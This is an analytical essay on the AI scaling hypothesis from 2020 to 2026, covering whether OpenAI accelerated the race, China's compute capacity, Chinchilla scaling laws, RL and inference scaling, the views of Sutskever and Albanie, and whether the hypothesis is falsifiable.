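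One reader asked what a cool project was and why it would be safer. Another rejected the change of plan. The author had stopped planning for the case where alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) is very hard, because everyone was probably doomed in that case anyway. The reader replied that one should multiply the probability that alignment is hard by the good one could do if it is, then compare the result with the same product for the easy case. By that reader's estimate, working on the hard case was still worth more. The objection is a good one. People have less reason to avoid talking about scaling now that it's no longer a secret, but that doesn't make building AI products more useful than safety research.

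### Who sped up the race

Critics in the same safety community accuse Amodei's circle of speeding up the race it was worried about. They say it scaled GPT-2 and GPT-3 faster than anyone else would have, published the method and later founded a competitor. One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

The standard reply is that others would have scaled anyway. A commenter argued this in August 2020, noting that Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought and that Microsoft had reached 17 billion. Bigger models worked better and hardware was getting cheaper, so the commenter thought that without OpenAI, others would have reached the same point one paper at a time, with a delay of "at best a handful of years".

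Gwern disagreed about how much this would matter. He thought Google Brain and DeepMind had the resources but not the conviction, and he noted that companies could have trained networks like AlexNet years before a graduate student did. If AGI was perhaps a decade away, a few years was much of the remaining time.

Rivals overtook GPT-3 in size within two years, but they did it after seeing GPT-3, so this supports the reply less than it first seems to. According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and a researcher who had moved there from OpenAI had already circulated a memo in favour of scaling them. Google's leaders still turned down a proposal to pool their compute for one giant model, and accepted it only when ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders weren't interested either. This fits Gwern's account of what the other companies intended in 2020. OpenAI's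 own results changed their plans, which strengthens the charge against OpenAI.

The charge that these researchers accelerated AI is therefore well supported, at least for the years up to ChatGPT. How much they accelerated it is still a guess, because several companies were already building larger models.

The 2020 discussion also considered whether the acceleration was harmful. One argument was that spending more on compute early uses up the overhang, so later progress is smoother and less surprising. A critic replied that this helps only if progress slows before AGI, and asked what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI during the speed-up. An early start also leaves safety researchers less time, which they would have to weigh against a smoother path.

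### A scaling-pilled government

The worry about spreading the idea had become a joke by 2024. When Dwarkesh Patel asked his two guests what a scaling-pilled Xi Jinping would do, one of them, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, told the other not to answer because "that's bad for AI safety", but they then answered at length.

Jon Y said that if he were Xi, he would contact every Chinese national abroad with family in China and demand technical recipes and the names of suppliers. He compared this to Yugoslavia's nuclear weapons programme, whose scientists told the secret police what they needed and got it. Dylan Patel thought China could simply hire many of the people it wanted, as its chipmaker SMIC had done with engineers from Taiwan.

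His main proposal was to put China's chips in one place. China was legally importing more than a million Nvidia chips a year, weakened to comply with American export rules, and making some of its own. But its best models seemed to come from a company with 10,000 to 16,000 chips, while American laboratories were training on 100,000. He thought power would be no obstacle, because China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months, perhaps near the Three Gorges Dam, and could hide it by replacing an aluminium mill that used five times as much electricity.

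Both guests also saw drawbacks. A single national project might crush independent companies such as DeepSeek, put a political appointee in charge and leave fewer teams to try different ideas. Jon Y added that one enormous site would be an attractive target for sabotage. A government that believes in scaling has a reason to centralise its chips, but also a reason to spread them out if it believes in trial and error.

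That November, in *The State of Chinese AI*, Gwern made a deliberately extreme case against the idea of a close race. He thought China probably had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, scattered a dozen here and a thousand there, and that export controls worked by preventing any one company from assembling a huge, reliable cluster. He also doubted that anyone in China wanted to take the risk, because investors could hold the founders of a failed startup personally liable and large companies mostly copied what had already worked in the West. He admitted he knew no Mandarin and didn't believe all of this very strongly.

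He suggested checking after a year whether the world's best AI data centre was in China, and it wasn't. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record-holding sites it names all belong to American companies.

Epoch AI has also examined one of China's largest sites, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top is only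 about an eighth of Colossus 2. Horinger in November 2026 was roughly as powerful as the record holder of August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Judging roughly from the same figures, China has not centralised its chips in the way Dylan Patel proposed. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, but Horinger had used only about 11 percent of them by August, and at least two other Chinese sites may be just as large. Cottier and Bye count each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, so all of them together would equal about 690,000 H100s, or some 60 percent of Colossus 2. Even if China centralised them, it would also need many imported chips to match the biggest American site.

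Electricity doesn't explain the gap. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, say China's vast construction of new power supply could help it catch up. Chips are much scarcer. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, and say that export controls limit Huawei's most important ways of improving. So Horinger is weak evidence about what China's leaders believe, since a government convinced of scaling but short of chips might have built much the same site.

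## How the belief has fared, 2022 to 2026

### Chinchilla

In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been scaling language models inefficiently. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make a model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models on different amounts of text and concluded that model size and text should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each for ten times more compute.

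Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer can trade one for the other without changing the amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it averaged 67.5 percent, over 7 points more than Gopher.

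| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it over the course of a run so that the parameters can settle. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run. When they measured a model's loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have achieved. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

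Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for size and text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Gwern's 2020 curve had no such floor, so anyone who extrapolated it far enough would have predicted a loss of zero. Adding parameters alone was a mistake because increasing N doesn't reduce the last term, which shrinks only when the developer trains on more text.

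This corrected a scaling law but did not refute the strong scaling hypothesis. Believers could take it as good news, since the same compute could now produce a better model. But it also increased the amount of text needed for training. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute needs about 32 trillion tokens, three times what Jones had allowed for in 2020.

Developers soon abandoned the new ratio as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users can save money by training a small model on far more text than the ratio recommends.

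### The disappointing models of 2024

Late in 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. People in the industry who had promised years of further scaling began saying that the era of making models bigger was over.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor had long criticised the hype about scaling, but in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that December, they thought this reversal was premature too. They accepted that the companies had trained larger models and not released them. The models might have been no better than GPT-4, or the companies might have had technical trouble spreading training runs over several data centres. Developers had already used most of the easily available text for models like GPT-4, so they needed new ideas to go on scaling, and nobody outside the companies knew how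 many they had tried. Google, for instance, might learn something useful by training on YouTube videos instead of their transcripts.

They also advised readers to stop deferring to insiders. Ilya Sutskever had reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money. He later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had much less money than its rivals, and this gave him reason to say that ideas mattered more. The warning about his motives is fair, though he could have been right both times.

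Later scores suggest that the older kind of model, which answers without first reasoning at length, was still improving, but slowly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best models of the older kind improved by about 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5 scored 138 almost two years later. By then OpenAI had already released o1, which does reason before answering and scored 143, so investors had evidence that the newer approach was working better.

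### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI improved o1 by adding compute in two places other than pretraining. One was reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes out its reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The other was inference scaling, which means spending more compute when somebody uses the model. The parameters don't change, but the model writes more reasoning before it answers.

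In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate how much extra inference compute and extra reinforcement learning (RL) compute each improve a model's performance. He used OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 percent to 80, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33 percent to 66. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take 10,000 times more RL compute. This is consistent with a later chart for o1 and its successor o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26 percent to 88.

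Ord then compared inference and RL scaling with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier research suggested that matching one of these jumps with inference alone would take about 1,000 times more compute. He assumed that RL would again need twice as many orders of magnitude, or about 1,000,000 times more.

| Improvement | Pretraining | Inference | RL |
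|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score from 20 to 80 percent | no estimate | 100× | 10,000× |
| One GPT generation | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

RL is inefficient because the model may write thousands of tokens and then get a single score, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token. Companies could still scale it up easily at first because they had started with so little. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds only about 9 percent to the total. Once the two are equal, multiplying RL by ten makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump from easy RL scaling after GPT-5. After that, companies would depend on inference scaling, which raises the cost of every use of the model.

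His figures are very rough. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and other companies keep such data secret. A percentage score on one mathematics competition is also a poor measure of general ability. The millionfold figure comes from multiplying two uncertain exchange rates, so a small change in either would change the result greatly. If RL needed one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as inference, instead of twice as many, the million would shrink to about 30,000.

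Ord's estimates also assume that the method stays the same. Sutskever has suggested one improvement, a "value function" that estimates partway through a problem whether an approach is working. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. A model with a good value function could learn from a bad approach long before it reached a wrong answer, and get more from the same compute.

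Progress since then has not slowed as Ord's argument implied it would. The highest score on the Epoch index rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and another 24 in the next 15 months. His estimates could still be right if better methods made up for poor returns to compute. But his conclusion that people should expect AI to take longer to arrive looks wrong so far.

Narayanan and colleagues had a mixed record on the same subject. They correctly expected rapid improvement where a computer can check the answer, and smaller gains elsewhere. But they doubted that generating millions of tokens would help with any real problems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026) described an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox without human input. Each attack cost about $1,000, enough to buy many millions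 of tokens at the prices of such models.

### Sutskever and Albanie

In November 2025, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said it was now returning to research, "just with big computers". These dates are loose, since a year earlier he had told Reuters that the age of scaling was the 2010s.

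He thought companies had liked pretraining because it was a safer investment than research. They could be confident that putting more compute and data into a known recipe would produce a better model. But text is finite, and he thought the more basic problem was that today's models generalise much worse than people do. He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when it fixes the second.

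He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and probably has the better career. Companies often choose RL problems with public tests in mind, so a model can end up like the first student.

When people took this to mean that scaling was over, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements. The Decoder (2025) reports that he still expected "something important" to be missing. He therefore accepts the scaling laws but rejects the strong hypothesis, at least for networks trained as they are now.

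Sutskever also argued that good ideas need less compute than people think. His examples included AlexNet and the original transformer paper, in which he said no experiment used more than 64 graphics processors. This argument suits SSI, which had raised $3 billion and couldn't outspend its rivals. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. A company may be able to invent the next transformer with little compute, but it will need much more to find out which of its ideas is the right one.

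A month later, in *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie (2025) defended what he called the "Compute Theory of Everything". He writes that he was converted in early 2021, when a simple system with far more pretraining compute beat the clever computer vision networks he had spent months designing at Oxford. He walked around a park in shock for an afternoon and left with "the annoying zeal of a convert". In 2025 he watched senior engineers who had been publicly sceptical quietly start using AI in their own work.

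Albanie's theory comes from Hans Moravec, who in 1976 compared the computers at Stanford with the human optic nerve and found them more than a million times too slow. In 1998 Moravec wrote that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. Albanie thinks this is still true, and since much larger computing clusters are on the way, he doesn't expect progress to level off. As evidence of recent progress he cites the research group METR, which measures how long software tasks take people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best model, that length rose from about 5 minutes in early 2024 to nearly 5 hours by late 2025.

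Sutskever and Albanie disagree less than their slogans suggest. Moravec's rule describes what researchers achieve with better hardware, and they may achieve it by finding new algorithms, so the rule is compatible with both the weak and strong versions of Gwern's scaling hypothesis. Sutskever made a similar point to Patel about the 1990s, when people had good ideas but computers too small to prove them. They differ about what is scarce now. Albanie expects more hardware to keep producing better AI, while Sutskever thinks there are already "more companies than ideas".

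### Why scaling is hard in practice

Engineers' experience suggests that compute and ideas are hard to separate. In August 2026 Beren described scaling as a "regime" that developers reach only when several things work at once. They need a training goal that a model can't satisfy by a shortcut, rich enough data, a stable network, a good method for adjusting its parameters, and the engineering to run the training on thousands of chips. If one of these fails, a bigger model may be no better or may not train at all.

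Some faults appear only in large models. For example, a programming mistake might let a trace of the next token leak into the model's input. Small experiments look fine because a small model can't exploit the leak, but a large one learns to use it and its training collapses. This helps explain why researchers took so long to discover scaling. Anybody could try a bigger network, but it usually didn't work.

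A smooth curve can also mislead because a scaling law predicts loss on a particular collection of text. A model trained on ordinary web pages will learn a lot about celebrity gossip and internet forums before it learns much advanced mathematics, because mathematics is rare there. A developer who collects more mathematics can get the same skill from a much smaller model. Beren therefore thinks scaling of the kind studied by Kaplan and Hoffmann has played a fairly small part in recent progress. His judgement comes from practical experience and is hard to check, since the leading companies publish so little about how they train their models.

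### The record of November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index when it came out in November 2026, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A line drawn at that rate from o1-mini, one of those models, reaches only about 167 by November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues call the result notable but point out that it is "just one data point".

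There is more evidence for the longer trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress on three of the measures clearly sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which tests models on unusual programming problems with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly measure mathematics and programming, where RL works best.

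High scores also don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

The index can't show how much of the improvement came from compute. A new model usually has more compute than the last one, but also better data, algorithms and training methods, and its score reflects all of them together. Reasoning models don't isolate a cause either, because developers increased RL and inference compute at about the same time. Separating the effects would require training one model by an old method with today's compute, and another by today's method with the old amount. The first experiment would be very expensive, and probably nobody would want to use the resulting model.

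Families of models offer a partial substitute, because a company trains them in broadly the same way at different sizes. Meta released three versions of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The version with 8 billion parameters scores 115 on the index, the 70-billion version 125, and the 405-billion version 129. Size clearly helped, but the second increase in size raised the score much less than the first, even after allowing for the smaller multiple. This comparison is rough, because the uncertainty on each score is several points. Meta's Llama 2, released a year earlier and also with 70 billion parameters, scores 114. Meta therefore gained about 12 points in a year at the same size by changing the data and training, which may have included more compute.

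According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Progress on the index accelerated as this growth slowed. The comparison is loose because a company can devote more of its chips to one model, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress simply follows the total amount of hardware.

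### Could anything refute the belief?

In June 2024 the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argued in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the interesting version of the scaling hypothesis makes no prediction that could fail. They use "weak" and "strong" differently from Gwern. Their weak version is just the scaling law that loss falls with compute along a power law, which an experiment could refute by showing, for example, that the curve has gone flat. Their strong version is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Since it doesn't specify which abilities or when, a believer can always respond to a disappointing result by asking for a bigger model.

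They add that some abilities may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the tests. If a test marks a sum as correct only when every digit is right, a model can improve steadily and still score almost nothing. When researchers gave GPT models partial credit for arithmetic, the apparent jump became a smooth improvement. The jump is still real for a user who needs the whole sum to be right, and the calculation behind it is the same as in Douglas's ten-step job.

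Their objection works less well against Gwern's strong hypothesis. GPT-3 could have counted against it, and later models did count against Nostalgebraist's opposite forecast. The two disagreed clearly enough about future models for evidence to test their claims. Gwern's hypothesis is still hard to refute in one respect, because he didn't say how large a network would have to be.

A believer can also protect the hypothesis by changing what "scaling" means. If every successful use of compute counts as scaling, no successful method can be evidence against the hypothesis. Beren notes that since GPT-3 the industry has applied the word to parameters, compute, data, data quality, RL and the length of a model's reasoning. Only pretraining has widely accepted public scaling laws. When Patel asked what companies were scaling now, Sutskever said that if somebody found a whole new way to train models,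 it would be unclear whether to call it scaling or "just using your resources".

Some of this broadening is legitimate. Gwern's definition mentioned training on many tasks as well as a lot of data, so he can reasonably count RL. Developers also didn't have to build the separate modules for logic or planning that his weak hypothesis predicted. They kept a general network and found new ways to train and run it. But someone who said in 2020 that pretraining alone would be enough can't claim the success of RL as confirmation.

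Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers publish their predictions before running an experiment. A believer in the scaling hypothesis could do this by naming the training method, the amount of compute and the ability they should produce. Even the broadest version of the hypothesis, that people will keep finding general methods that turn more compute into more ability, could fail such a test. It would be very hard to believe if compute kept growing for several years and the best models stopped improving whatever anyone tried.
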